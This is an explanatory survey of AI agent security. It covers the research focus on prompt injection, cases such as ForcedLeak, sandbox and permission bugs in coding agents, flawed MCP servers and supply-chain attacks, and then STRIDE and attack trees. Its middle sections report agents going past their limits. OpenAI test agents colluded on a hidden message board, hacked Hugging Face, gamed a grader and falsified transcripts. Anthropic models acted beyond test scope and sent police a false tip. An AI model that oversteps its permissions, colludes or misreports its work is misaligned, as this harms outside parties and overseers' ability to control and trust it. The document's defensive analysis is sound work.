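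The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, drew on discussions with experts inside and outside the Forum for *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (June 2026). The document describes prompt injection first, followed by memory poisoning and compromised tools. It focuses on attacks but also mentions that an agent can cause harm by misunderstanding a harmless request. In the Forum's account, a compromised tool can both run malicious code and inject instructions into the model, so this supply-chain threat partly overlaps with prompt injection.

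### Which explanations hold up?

Prompt injection was new, serious and unsolved, and the early authors said so. Willison was amused at first but became concerned within days because there was no known fix. Greshake and colleagues called indirect injection "completely uninvestigated". These statements explain why this research began, and researchers can keep proposing and breaking new defenses while the problem is unsolved.

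But other new and serious problems got much less attention. Greshake and colleagues warned in 2023 that attackers could use injections to make a system unusable, and later researchers showed that injections could trap agents in endless loops. Yet Wang and colleagues found that none of the defenses in the 41 papers they reviewed protected against such attacks. Novelty and seriousness therefore can't fully explain what researchers chose to study, even within prompt injection.

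A second explanation is that injections are easy to demonstrate and need no special access. Zhan and colleagues gave the "low technical requirements" as one reason for building their benchmark, but they meant that attackers would find injections easy, which is a good reason to worry about them. Researchers may also have chosen the topic because it was easy for them, but this is an inference. Shahriar and colleagues suggested something similar when they found that many papers attacked an agent through its conversation. Wang and colleagues' review is consistent with both reasons, since 16 of its 37 attack papers used handwritten templates. The number of papers can't show which reason mattered more, because either would lead to many papers with simple attacks.

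Prompt injection also suits the kind of benchmark that machine-learning researchers already use, because an injection is text that fits into a marked place, and a program can usually tell whether it worked. Work on the new benchmarks shows the influence of this older format. Zhan and colleagues took their main score from earlier work on attacking language models. Debenedetti and colleagues compared their design with existing benchmarks for small perturbations and jailbreaks, and wanted to improve on the fixed attacks that many of those benchmarks used.

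There is less evidence that the format drew researchers to the topic or that conferences favored papers because of it. The Frontier Model Forum notes that many problems in agent security still lack standard benchmarks. That might be why fewer people study them, but it could equally be a result of low interest.

Official lists seem to reinforce the focus on prompt injection, though they can't have started it, since Willison named the attack before OWASP published its first list. David C mentions OWASP's ranking when introducing the problem, and the Frontier Model Forum cites David C's article in its description of prompt injection. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly cites the same ranking as a sign that the security community no longer treats the threat as theoretical. Jason Rebholz, who runs the agent security company Evoke Security, says in a press release from OWASP (2026)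 that OWASP's research was one of the only resources available when he began working on agents. Evoke sponsors the project, so he is not a neutral source, but his account shows how a list can shape a company's early thinking.

The lists may also reinforce themselves, though nobody has shown that they do. Practitioners who hear every year that injection is the greatest risk may be more likely to vote for it, and the vote decides most of the ranking.

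The evidence about products is weaker still. OWASP has a sponsorship program and a directory of security products, but its announcement of the latest directory divides the market into generative AI security, agentic security and red-teaming, with no category for prompt injection. David C warns buyers about any product that claims to stop injections, so some companies clearly sell such protection. Customers and commentators also expect AI developers to address the subject. In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), Willison complained that OpenAI had launched a web browser with too little detail about its defenses against injection. OpenAI's head of information security soon posted a long explanation.

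### What researchers say about choosing threats

Researchers rarely explain in their papers why they chose one threat over another, so interviews can help. For *Human-Centered Threat Modeling in Practice*, Usman, Zou and Zappala (2025) interviewed 23 researchers who study threats that people face in their own lives, such as harassment or surveillance by a partner. Most worked at universities, and half had published at least 22 papers.

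Many researchers chose a topic because they cared about a particular group of people. One had a relative with a disability, and another ran a laboratory whose research followed the interests of the students it attracted. Others began with a technology, including one who noticed that the payment app Venmo made transactions public by default and decided to study what people thought of that. They tended to avoid communities they didn't know well, and some avoided long studies because it was hard to keep participants.

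The interviewees also described pressure from reviewers. Some felt they had to use large surveys or standard measures of agreement between coders, even when other methods would have suited the question better. Reviewers wanted novelty and clear solutions to problems that might not have any. Building a system and improving it over several years brought little academic reward, and the graduate students who led many projects usually left once they had published. One interviewee admitted that researchers sometimes decide which threats matter for the people they study, and forget that those people may have different priorities.

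The interviews by Usman and colleagues are direct evidence that practical and personal considerations affect which threats researchers study. It is uncertain how much of this applies to agent security. The interviews didn't ask about AI agents, and the need to earn a community's trust has no obvious counterpart in a study of a simulated email account. The participants also all came from North America and Europe, some had personal connections to the interviewers, and people may misremember their reasons or make them sound neater than they were.

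The pressure from reviewers probably carries over better, because many of these researchers publish at major security conferences that also accept machine learning work. Reviewers who want large samples may also like a benchmark with hundreds of cases. But the demand for novelty could push researchers away from a crowded topic, unless a new variation on prompt injection counts as novel enough. Interviews with agent researchers could help settle this, but nobody seems to have done them yet.

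### Is the focus justified?

It makes sense for many researchers to study prompt injection because it can lead to so many other harms. An attacker who controls what an agent does can use any of its permissions, whether to steal files, send money or plant false memories. David C advises designers to assume that a successful injection is as bad as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools.

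The problem may also be permanent. David C says a system may be a poor use for a language model if it can't tolerate the risk that remains after every precaution. AI developers are also cautious. OpenAI called prompt injection a "frontier security challenge" in the title of a November 2025 article, and the Frontier Model Forum advises companies not to rely on detecting injections.

In September 2025, researchers at the security company Noma disclosed ForcedLeak, a set of weaknesses in Salesforce's Agentforce, which companies use to run agents on their customer records. O'Reilly's article gives its severity as 9.4 out of 10. An outsider could put instructions in an ordinary web form, and an employee who later asked the agent about that form could unknowingly trigger the theft of customer data.

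ForcedLeak also depended on a more traditional mistake. Salesforce's list of trusted web addresses included one whose registration had expired, and the researchers bought it for about five dollars. The agent could then send data there without arousing suspicion. Either better resistance to injection or an up-to-date list would have stopped this attack. Because researchers found the flaw, the case proves that a widely sold product was vulnerable, but not that criminals were exploiting it.

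Evidence that criminals use prompt injection is growing but still thin. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools to attack agents this way, which shows intent but not how often they succeed. The O'Reilly article mentions hundreds of malicious agent extensions that steal data or secretly inject instructions. These are real attacks, but they reach the agent through software that someone installed, so one could just as reasonably call them supply-chain attacks.

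Even if injection deserves to be the top priority, that doesn't mean researchers should spend most of their effort on recognizing malicious text. The O'Reilly article argues that the harmful action is the real breach, and recommends checking each action against fixed rules, much as Mellafe Zuvic does. For example, a firm limit on the invoices an agent can approve would also catch some of the agent's own mistakes.

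People who rank prompt injection first increasingly give similar advice. Wilson wants companies to assume that AI will sometimes be fooled and to restrict what it can reach. The Frontier Model Forum recommends a rule of thumb based on what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of these makes an agent much less useful for stealing data, but it also makes the agent less useful to its owner. An email assistant, for example, normally needs all three.

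Checks on actions also have limits. They work best when a request has a fixed form, such as a payment with an amount and a recipient, and they can't settle questions of judgment, such as whether an email is a scam. If an agent writes and runs its own code, a check can allow or block the code, but it can't control what the code does once it is running. To limit that, the O'Reilly article recommends running the code in an isolated environment and restricting where it can send data.

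## What falls outside a prompt-injection threat model?

The fixed rules and isolated environments that limit a hijacked agent are ordinary software, and researchers have found many bugs in them. A threat model built around malicious text tends to leave those bugs out. It also leaves out harmful programs that people install themselves, stolen access keys, and agents that do damage when nobody is attacking them.

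### Ordinary flaws in agent software

A coding agent writes and edits programs on a developer's computer, so it needs to run commands and change files. Most products restrict both. At the Black Hat Asia security conference in 2026, Ashkenazi and Tsukerman of Palo Alto Networks described in *Bad Vibes* how often those restrictions fail. They found the same few kinds of bug in more than 20 products, including ones from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, and had over 81 reports when they stopped counting.

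| Restriction | How it failed | Reports | CVEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of commands the agent may run without asking the user | The check misread some commands, so forbidden ones ran as well | 26 | 7 |
| A ban on changing sensitive files | The check did not recognize every way of reaching a protected file | 43 | 9 |
| A sandbox, meaning an isolated environment for running commands | Commands inside the sandbox could affect the computer outside it | 13 | 1 |

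A CVE is an entry in the public catalog of known software vulnerabilities. The talk's closing slide gives a total of 18 CVEs, one more than the table.

The file bugs matter because a project folder often contains the agent's own settings, including the list of commands it may run without asking for permission. An agent that can change those settings can lift its own restrictions. The sandboxes usually covered only the tool that runs commands, while the tools that read and write files worked outside them, so most of the command and file bugs also got past the sandbox. One way of handling files was harmless until developers added a sandbox, and then became a flaw, just as Hardy's compiler was correct until someone gave it an extra permission.

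Ashkenazi and Tsukerman assume that the attacker gets in through prompt injection. The injection gives the attacker control of what the agent tries to do, and bugs in the code around the model turn that into control of the developer's computer. But that code would fail the same way if the agent tried a forbidden command for some other reason. The developers had assumed that a rule would hold if ordinary code enforced it.

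Not every company agreed that running commands after a prompt injection is a severe problem. The larger companies mostly fixed the bugs quickly but were slow to assign CVEs, and only about one report in five has one. Four companies paid about $50,000 in rewards between them. A product with few CVEs may have as many flaws as its competitors, and a risk ranking based on public vulnerability records, such as the incident count behind OWASP's 2026 list, will miss many bugs of this kind. Report counts can't be used to rank the products either, because the slides don't give the time the researchers spent on each product.

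Similar flaws are common in the tools that agents connect to. Oliveira and Fiser, in *Hunt Them All*, looked for them in more than 19,000 public code repositories for MCP servers. The two Trend Micro researchers couldn't read that much code themselves, so they used AI agents to narrow it down:

1. An agent based on Google's Gemini read the code and flagged 17,558 possible vulnerabilities.
2. A second agent using the same model removed obvious mistakes, which left just over 15,000.
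3. The researchers picked 2,287 of these at random, and an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 kept 438.
4. They checked the 438 by hand and confirmed that attackers could exploit 93.

The 93 confirmed flaws are 4.1 percent of the random sample. Oliveira and Fiser applied that percentage to 19,000 repositories and estimated that about 770 contain an exploitable flaw. Their range is 600 to 1,650, or 3.1 to 8.6 percent. The top of the range allows for the agent in the third step having thrown out 40 percent of the real flaws.

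This calculation mixes units, because 4.1 percent is a share of flagged flaws, not of repositories. Applied to the roughly 15,000 flagged flaws, it gives about 610 flaws. Those would be in fewer than 610 repositories, since one repository can have several (the 93 confirmed flaws came from 68 repositories). However, the first agent may have missed some flaws, which the range doesn't account for. The estimate is good enough to show that hundreds of these servers are probably exploitable, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

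SQL injection, the attack that prompt injection is named after, was the most common confirmed flaw, at 26 percent, so it is still a problem in the tools that agents use. Another 22.5 percent let an attacker run code on the server, and 19 percent gave access to files outside the intended folder. The study does not discuss prompt injection. An attacker could send a harmful request to such a server through an injected agent, or directly if the server accepts direct connections. Whoever installs the server assumes that its code does nothing beyond what is in its description.

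Oliveira and Fiser had to choose a threat model to decide what counted as a vulnerability. Most MCP servers don't check who is connecting to them, and the researchers chose not to count this. They also set aside 56.4 percent of the 438 flaws they checked by hand as irrelevant in context. Some of these were in servers that run on the user's own machine, where anyone able to reach the server directly would already have more serious access. But they point out that an attacker who took over the service that connects an agent to its model could exploit such a flaw. It would then count as a way into the user's computer, even though the server's code hadn't changed.

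A vulnerability in OpenClaw, an agent that people can run on their own computers, did not involve injected text. *CVE-2026-25253 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, NVD, reports that versions before 2026.1.29 could send a secret access token to an outside address without asking the user. According to GitLab's advisory database, if the user clicked a malicious link or visited a malicious site, an attacker could obtain the token, change the agent's safety settings and run commands on the computer.

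Some users had set OpenClaw to accept connections only from the computer it was running on, and probably thought this kept outsiders away. They were vulnerable too, because their own browser made the connection that leaked the token.

Many people called this the first CVE for an AI agent, although the label isn't official. The Config Pig's *The First Agentic CVE Is a 1990s Web Bug*, an anonymous commentary, argues that the flaw combined two mistakes web developers have known about for more than a decade, and that companies should pay for ordinary web security before exotic AI defenses. It adds that a stolen token for a normal website gives the thief one user's data and whatever that user can do on the site, while a stolen token for an agent gives the thief something that can run commands and, reportedly, turn off its own confirmation prompts. One vulnerability is weak evidence for how to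 divide a security budget, and as of June 2026 the US government had not listed this one as known to be exploited.

### Software and keys that people trusted

In a supply-chain attack, the victim installs the harmful software. longform.social reports that the security company HiddenLayer found a case on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Someone had copied the description of a real OpenAI release almost word for word and added a program that installed malware on Windows computers to steal passwords and keys. The fake release topped the platform's list of trending models and showed about 244,000 downloads in less than 18 hours. HiddenLayer thought those numbers were almost certainly inflated to make the release look legitimate.

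This attack relied on people treating a familiar name and a high download count as signs of safety. It didn't require a model to read anything, so a defense that made models immune to injected instructions would not have helped anyone who ran the program.

Agent skills are harder to classify, because a malicious skill that does its damage through code rather than instructions to the model doesn't involve injection. Creative Collaboration's *Hugging Face and ClawHub compromised with hundreds of malicious AI models* (2026) reported in May that attackers had put hundreds of malicious models and skills on Hugging Face and ClawHub, a site for sharing skills. The number is uncertain, since The Config Pig found that published counts of malicious skills conflict and that no primary source confirms them.

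Stolen credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, are a different problem because a server normally treats whoever sends a valid credential as its owner. The best-documented recent case is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by agents under test at OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet, all with read and write access.

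The credentials gave the agents only limited access, so they also exploited previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software, then collected more powerful credentials from the servers they reached. Within two days of finding the first credentials, they had administrator-level control over several groups of servers, along with keys to databases, code and cloud services. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company revoked and replaced the affected credentials and found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform.

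Excessive permissions also mattered on OpenAI's side. The company had cut the agents off from the internet but let them install software through an internal service, which could reach the internet to download packages. The agents got the service to send other requests for them, which made it a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler. They later gained administrator rights over it. None of this required injecting text into a language model, because the service was conventional software.

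OpenAI had assumed that an agent with no internet connection of its own could not use the internet. That could be true only if no system the agent could reach forwarded its requests to the internet.

### Damage without an attacker

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to. The company was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures hacking ability. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software and retrieve secret data, called a flag, to prove it had succeeded. OpenAI used fewer safeguards than in its public products because it wanted to know what the models could do.

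The benchmark's developers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks. Of the 898 tasks, there were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. Agents that got stuck started looking for ways to cheat.

OpenAI let Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models independently, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, examine the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board, although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of the agents later took part in the attack.

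Many agents already had a way to work out their flags. But they had read about the benchmark online and expected the grader to check how they had obtained the flag as well as whether it was correct. They searched Hugging Face partly for clues about that check. OpenAI describes looking up solutions online as a main cause of the incident, while Wijk and colleagues think learning how the grader worked mattered more than stealing answers. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how agents obtained their flags, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

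The agents recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway because they expected the results to be useful to the other agents and were generally inclined to help them.

Several of OpenAI's assumptions failed at once. Its isolation did not keep the agents apart or offline, and agents in a hacking test went beyond the target. The record of what they did was not fully reliable either, because at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained commands or results that an agent had falsified. All the examples that Wijk and colleagues noticed were small tests meant to fool the grader rather than people, but they could not rule out better-hidden falsifications. A company that relies on transcripts to learn what its agents did is assuming that the agents can't edit them.

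OpenAI had early warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and the security team rebuilt the affected service, incidentally erasing the message board. The leaders of that response did not know what the messages meant, and the evaluations resumed. Agents had set up a new board by July 8. OpenAI's monitoring issued an alert on July 19, three days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in.

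The outside investigation covered only the period up to July 13. OpenAI set the dates and could remove non-public information from the text, though the investigators say that, apart from the redactions they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They had too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a smaller part in the incident. The broad findings agree with OpenAI's account, but the exact counts are estimates.

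For Hugging Face, the attack came from outside. When it published its first statement on July 16, it knew that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not which model powered them. The same event therefore belongs in two different threat models. Hugging Face needed to consider an outsider with many capable agents, a threat it said the industry had been forecasting, while OpenAI needed to consider its own agents.

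Three Anthropic reports describe similar incidents, which differ in how much access the testers meant to give the model. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in tests built by an outside partner. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, includes tasks on ordinary websites.

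| Test | Internet access the testers intended | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tests by Anthropic's partner | None, and the model's instructions said so | A configuration error connected the models to the internet, and they gained unauthorized access to real systems |
| Hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute | Switched on deliberately | In 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organizations |
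| Made-up tasks on randomly chosen web pages | Live websites | Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a false tip about an unsolved murder |

The most obvious failure in the partner's tests was the testers' own, because the models were instructed to hack a simulated network but the network was real. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, one model attacked a company's website in four runs, and another uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Anyone who downloaded that package would have faced a supply-chain attack, even though no criminal was behind it.

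The internet connection in the UK test was intentional, so a configuration error can't explain what happened. The testers' mistake was to expect a model with open access to stay within its assignment. Both kinds of test ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released models to prevent hacking, so the rate of 9 in 43 is weak evidence of how often the public versions would do something similar.

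These incidents were also hard to find. Anthropic first ran an automated search of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three of the four cases in the partner's tests. The search had missed the set of transcripts that contained the fourth. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

The October report describes four kinds of less serious behavior. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

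The false police tip shows how an apparently careful set of instructions can fail. Claude's job was to invent tasks on web pages and carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the rules. Claude was not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions." On a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, Claude filled in the tip form and wrote that it might have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

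The police first heard about the tip in October, more than two months later, when Anthropic told them. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the tip in their records, already marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such actions.

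Anthropic attributes most of the behavior in the October report to what it calls persistence, in which Claude, unable to complete a task as given, works around a restriction instead of stopping. OpenAI also lists persistence on apparently impossible tasks among the causes of the Hugging Face break-in. The threat models used in most prompt-injection research exclude this behavior because they assume that the user is honest and that the agent will behave acceptably unless someone interferes with it.

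### Is the prompt-injection model incomplete or wrong?

A defender of the focus on prompt injection could reply that many of these cases still start with injected text. The coding-agent bugs can be exploited only if something makes the agent issue a harmful command, and injection is the most likely cause. ForcedLeak combined an injection with an expired web address. On this view, the usual threat model identifies the right attacker and entry point, and researchers only need to follow the attack further.

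That is largely correct for the coding agents. Better resistance to injection would make the bugs harder to reach, and fixing the bugs would limit the harm from a successful injection. A developer whose threat model covered only injection would still know where most attacks begin.

The reply can even be stretched to cover part of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI found that its agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents. One agent reasoned that it should not run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. This message might count as prompt injection if the term covers any text that a model wrongly takes as an instruction.

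But injected messages can't explain why the board existed. The first agent to post on it had received no messages and was asking for help with an impossible task. Many of the others found the board while looking for ways to cheat. Perfect resistance to injected text might have slowed the spread of the attack, but the agents would still have had reasons to look for a way around the grader.

Injected text played no part in the OpenClaw vulnerability, the fake OpenAI release or, as far as the published accounts show, the false police tip. A prompt-injection threat model is therefore the wrong one for these cases. It is still reasonable for studying injection, but a company is mistaken to treat a good score on an injection benchmark as evidence that an agent is safe to deploy.

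However, a defense can cover more than the threat model that inspired it. Kolluri and colleagues describe a trusted-action rule, which allows an action only if the decision to take it came from a trusted context. Claude had read an outside web page before it filled in the police form, so the rule would probably have stopped the submission if someone had classed submitting a form as an action that needs a check.

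The rule would have been less useful in ExploitGym, where the agent's task was to run hostile code. Safety there depended on the isolation around the agent, which had flaws. This is one reason some researchers start from operating-system or access-control principles and ask what a program could do if it were entirely hostile.

### Overlooked threats and neglected ones

A threat can be missing from a threat model because nobody thought of it or because people knew about it and worked on something else. Most of the software flaws in agent products were already well known. SQL injection is decades old, and the mistakes behind the OpenClaw vulnerability had been on standard lists for years. Supply-chain attacks were also foreseeable, as the US Air Force's panel was worried about tampered software in 1972.

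Researchers have neglected some of these more than others. Skills and supply chains account for a respectable share of the sources that Truong-Le and colleagues reviewed. Shahriar and colleagues found very few attack papers that covered messages between agents, yet those messages were central to the largest incident so far.

Parts of the Hugging Face break-in were familiar as well. OpenAI points to decade-old work on reward hacking, its term for completing a task in an unintended way to get a higher score. The combination was unfamiliar, with hundreds of agents on separate tasks pooling their work to get past a check that didn't exist. It is hard to prove that nobody had imagined this. Someone at OpenAI had seen the beginnings of it in May, so at least part of the failure was that a warning didn't reach the people who needed it.

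The police form is a clearer example of an oversight, because Claude's instructions listed several harmful actions on real websites but left this one out.

The two problems need different remedies. A more thorough search for threats might have caught the missing rule about forms. It would have helped less with the coding agents, whose developers already knew that commands and files were dangerous and had built checks for both. They needed to test those checks more.

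Most of the threats here seem to have been known but neglected, rather than never considered, but published cases are a biased sample. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman found old kinds of bug because they looked for them, and Anthropic found its incidents by searching for signs of internet access. Nobody searches for a threat that nobody has considered, so it is less likely to appear in a report.

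## What do structured methods for finding threats do, and how well do they work?

A structured method is a repeatable procedure for listing threats, such as checking every part of a system against a fixed set of categories. It is meant to make people consider threats they would otherwise miss. Much of the evidence on how well such methods work concerns STRIDE, which began at Microsoft and is now the usual baseline for newer methods.

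### From expert judgment to a procedure

In 1999, Adam Shostack and Bruce Schneier published an analysis of smart cards that covered assets, attackers and kinds of threat. Shostack later described its attitude as "we experts have thought hard about these problems" and would like to share the results (*20 Years of STRIDE*, Shostack + Associates). Readers learned what the two experts thought about smart cards, but not how to examine other systems themselves.

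The same year, *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999) listed six categories of threat for Microsoft's product teams to look for while designing software. The paper remained internal to the company for more than a decade.

| Category | Meaning | Example from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be another user or system | A web page imitates the login screen to collect passwords |
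| Tampering | Changing data without permission | An intruder alters data as it crosses a network |
| Repudiation | Doing something and being able to deny it | Someone deletes sensitive files and no log records it |
| Information disclosure | Seeing data without the right to see it | An eavesdropper reads unencrypted traffic |
| Denial of service | Making a system unusable | A program takes up all the processor's time |
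| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers one should not have | A user becomes an administrator because nothing checks the change |

Many teams still relied on brainstorming. Shostack, who later ran threat modeling for Microsoft's secure development process, wrote in 2008 that even experts had trouble producing complete and repeatable results this way, and that other engineers found it harder. Microsoft had told engineers to "think like an attacker", which meant nothing to many of them. To help security experts understand the difficulty, Shostack suggested they try thinking like a professional chef. Most people doing the work had probably received no more than two hours of recent training, while some versions of the method had grown to 11 steps.

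Microsoft made a chart of which of the six categories to check for each kind of component. The chart came from an unpublished analysis of known vulnerabilities by two employees, Shawn Hernan and Michael Howard. It was therefore based on past failures, as Ross Anderson had recommended for cryptography in 1993. But these were the kinds of failure for which Microsoft issued security updates, and Shostack expected other organizations to extend or replace the chart. When a reviewer asked for evidence that Microsoft's choices were right, Shostack replied that he claimed only that they were useful.

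### STRIDE step by step

*Uncover Security Design Flaws Using The STRIDE Approach* (Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, 2006) demonstrates STRIDE on an invented company called Fabrikam. The company wants to collect accounting files from its salespeople's computers, analyze them on a central server and produce weekly reports.

1. The analysts draw a data-flow diagram. It shows processes (running programs), data stores (files and databases), data flows between them, and external entities, which are people or systems outside the designers' control.
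2. They mark the trust boundaries. Fabrikam has one, between the server and the salespeople's computers.
3. They look up the categories for each element in the chart and ask how each threat could occur there.
4. They plan a response to each threat, and repeat the process until they are comfortable with the threats that remain.

| Element | Categories to check | Example at Fabrikam |
|---|---|---|
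| Data flow | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | Someone alters sales figures on their way to the server |
| Data store | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | An attacker fills the database so that it accepts no new records |
| Process | All six | A fake collection program receives the sales data |
| External entity | Spoofing, repudiation | Someone poses as a salesperson |

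The server side of Fabrikam's first diagram has two processes, two data stores and three data flows, so the chart produces

(2 × 6) + (2 × 3) + (3 × 3) = 27 checks,

plus two for each external entity. Some of these checks reveal gaps in the design itself. While examining the list of authorized sales computers, for example, an analyst may realize that nobody has decided how salespeople will log in.

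The categories overlap. If an attacker removes a salesperson's computer from that list, the salesperson can no longer report sales, so the attack could count as tampering or denial of service. Hernan and colleagues call it tampering and advise readers not to worry about the label.

The diagram matters more, because the chart applies only to things someone has drawn. Fabrikam's first diagram shows data going into the analysis database but nobody reading it. The customer had not mentioned any readers, and a designer might consider them out of scope, but they could misuse the data. The revised diagram includes them. It also treats the salespeople's computers as external entities, because an attacker who controls one doesn't have to use Fabrikam's software.

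Applying trust boundaries also requires judgment. The data flow from the analysis program to its database lies entirely inside Fabrikam's boundary, so a strict theorist would skip it. Hernan and colleagues would spend less time on it than on data arriving over the internet, but they would still check it, because the designers may later move the database to another machine and the data would then cross a network.

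Even a complete set of checks can't prove that the whole system is secure. Hernan and colleagues point out that threats often appear only when people connect systems, because the connection breaks assumptions that held for each system separately. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) describes the same limit in a study that applied STRIDE to a test version of a power-grid system. The download service that gave OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents a way onto the internet was a problem of this kind.

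Such gaps are more likely when large companies divide up the work. At Microsoft, small teams often modeled only the features they were building, even though the rules also required a model of the whole product. Shostack wanted software that could compare a diagram with the finished code and find missing entry points or boundaries, but in 2008 this was still an open research problem.

### Attack trees and attack libraries

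An attack tree starts with the attacker's goal at the top and branches down into ways to achieve it. The attacker has to complete only one branch at an OR node, but every branch at an AND node. *Threat Modeling* (Shevchenko, Chick and colleagues, 2018), a survey of twelve methods, traces attack trees to Schneier's work in 1999, but Shostack + Associates point to an earlier version in a 1994 textbook by Edward Amoroso.

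If the analysts estimate what each step would cost, they can find the cheapest attack by working up from the bottom. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, and an AND node costs as much as all its branches together. Suppose a thief wants papers from a locked office and has three options, with invented prices:

| Option | Cost |
|---|---|
| Break the door | $500 |
| Bribe a cleaner | $2,000 |
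| Borrow a key ($50) and copy it ($100) | $150 |

The cheapest attack costs

min(500, 2,000, 50 + 100) = $150.

If the owner switches to keys that cost $1,000 to copy, the cost of the third option rises to $1,050 and breaking the door becomes the cheapest. Buying even better keys would then add no security. British banks were in a similar position when they protected their encryption keys while thieves intercepted cards in the post.

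The answer depends on how accurate the prices are and how complete the list of options is. If nobody thinks of the window, the tree will not include it. Shevchenko and colleagues consider attack trees useful only to people who already understand the system and its security well, because the method gives no guidance on finding the branches or judging the risks.

An attack library can supply some of that knowledge. It lists attacks that people have already seen or demonstrated, and analysts go through the entries to see which ones apply to their system. Three well-known libraries come from MITRE, a US nonprofit:

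- CAPEC describes general patterns of attack on software.
- ATT&CK lists attackers' tactics, meaning what they are trying to achieve at each stage of a break-in, and the techniques they use.
- ATLAS uses the same format for attacks on AI systems.

Analysts can combine the approaches. For example, *ThreatForest* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents build attack trees and match the trees' steps to entries in libraries such as ATT&CK.

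Attack libraries are good at reminding people of attacks that others have suffered, but they only include attacks that someone has recorded. STRIDE's chart came from past vulnerabilities too, but a category as broad as "tampering" can also cover an attack that nobody has tried.

Two papers on the Model Context Protocol (MCP) find existing threat catalogs incomplete. *MCP-38* (2026) calls ATT&CK the most mature catalog of attacker behavior but says it covers MCP threats only indirectly. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) argues that ATT&CK and ATLAS mainly describe concrete actions, such as opening a file, and fit less well when an attacker changes how a model reasons. Both papers promote a newer list of 38 MCP threats, so they may overstate what the older catalogs lack.

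*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scores 16 frameworks, including ATLAS, on how well they cover 193 threats to multi-agent systems. OWASP's guidance for agents scored highest, at 65.3 percent. The percentages appear to be average scores on a scale from 1 to 3. If so, a framework that covered none of the threats would still get 33 percent.

The list of threats is also a weak basis for scoring frameworks. A language model produced about 1,700 candidates, and only one certified specialist did the first review. Nguyen and colleagues had also told the model to look for threats that existing work on single AI systems did not cover, so frameworks based on that work were likely to score low.

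### How much do analysts miss?

*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) measured how well people apply STRIDE. Over three years, 57 master's students worked in teams to apply it to a system for publishing digital newspapers. They had lectures, a four-hour lab session and about ten days to finish at home, which was more training than most people at Microsoft got. In the third year, the system already had some security controls, and the teams drew much larger diagrams.

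| | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 41 in 10 teams | 16 in 4 teams |
| Average work per team | 25.1 hours | 73.75 hours |
| Reported threats that were wrong | 19% | 24% |
| Relevant threats that teams missed | 64% | 69% |

In the first two years, the average team found 21.1 real threats, reported 4.9 false ones and missed 38.7. Each real threat took about 33 minutes to find, not counting the time to write it up. Results varied widely between teams. One team found 53 real threats and missed two, but also reported 15 false ones, while another found eight and missed 52. Teams that spent more time did not reliably find more threats.

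The students rated the steps as easy or moderately difficult and seemed unaware of how much they had missed. Scandariato and colleagues warn that STRIDE can leave a team too confident in its analysis.

The experts who marked the reports counted a threat as missed only if it appeared in STRIDE's catalog, which the students were using. The results therefore measure how much beginners overlook even with a checklist. The teams could have missed a larger share of all threats, because the count excludes any real threats that the catalog leaves out.

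The study also had no group working without STRIDE, so it doesn't show whether the method is better than brainstorming. STRIDE may have helped the third-year students, who wrote security requirements before and after using it. Beforehand, they simply assumed the system would have some kind of login. Afterward, they considered fake servers that might deceive customers and insiders who might get around the access rules. But by then they had also spent many more hours studying the system.

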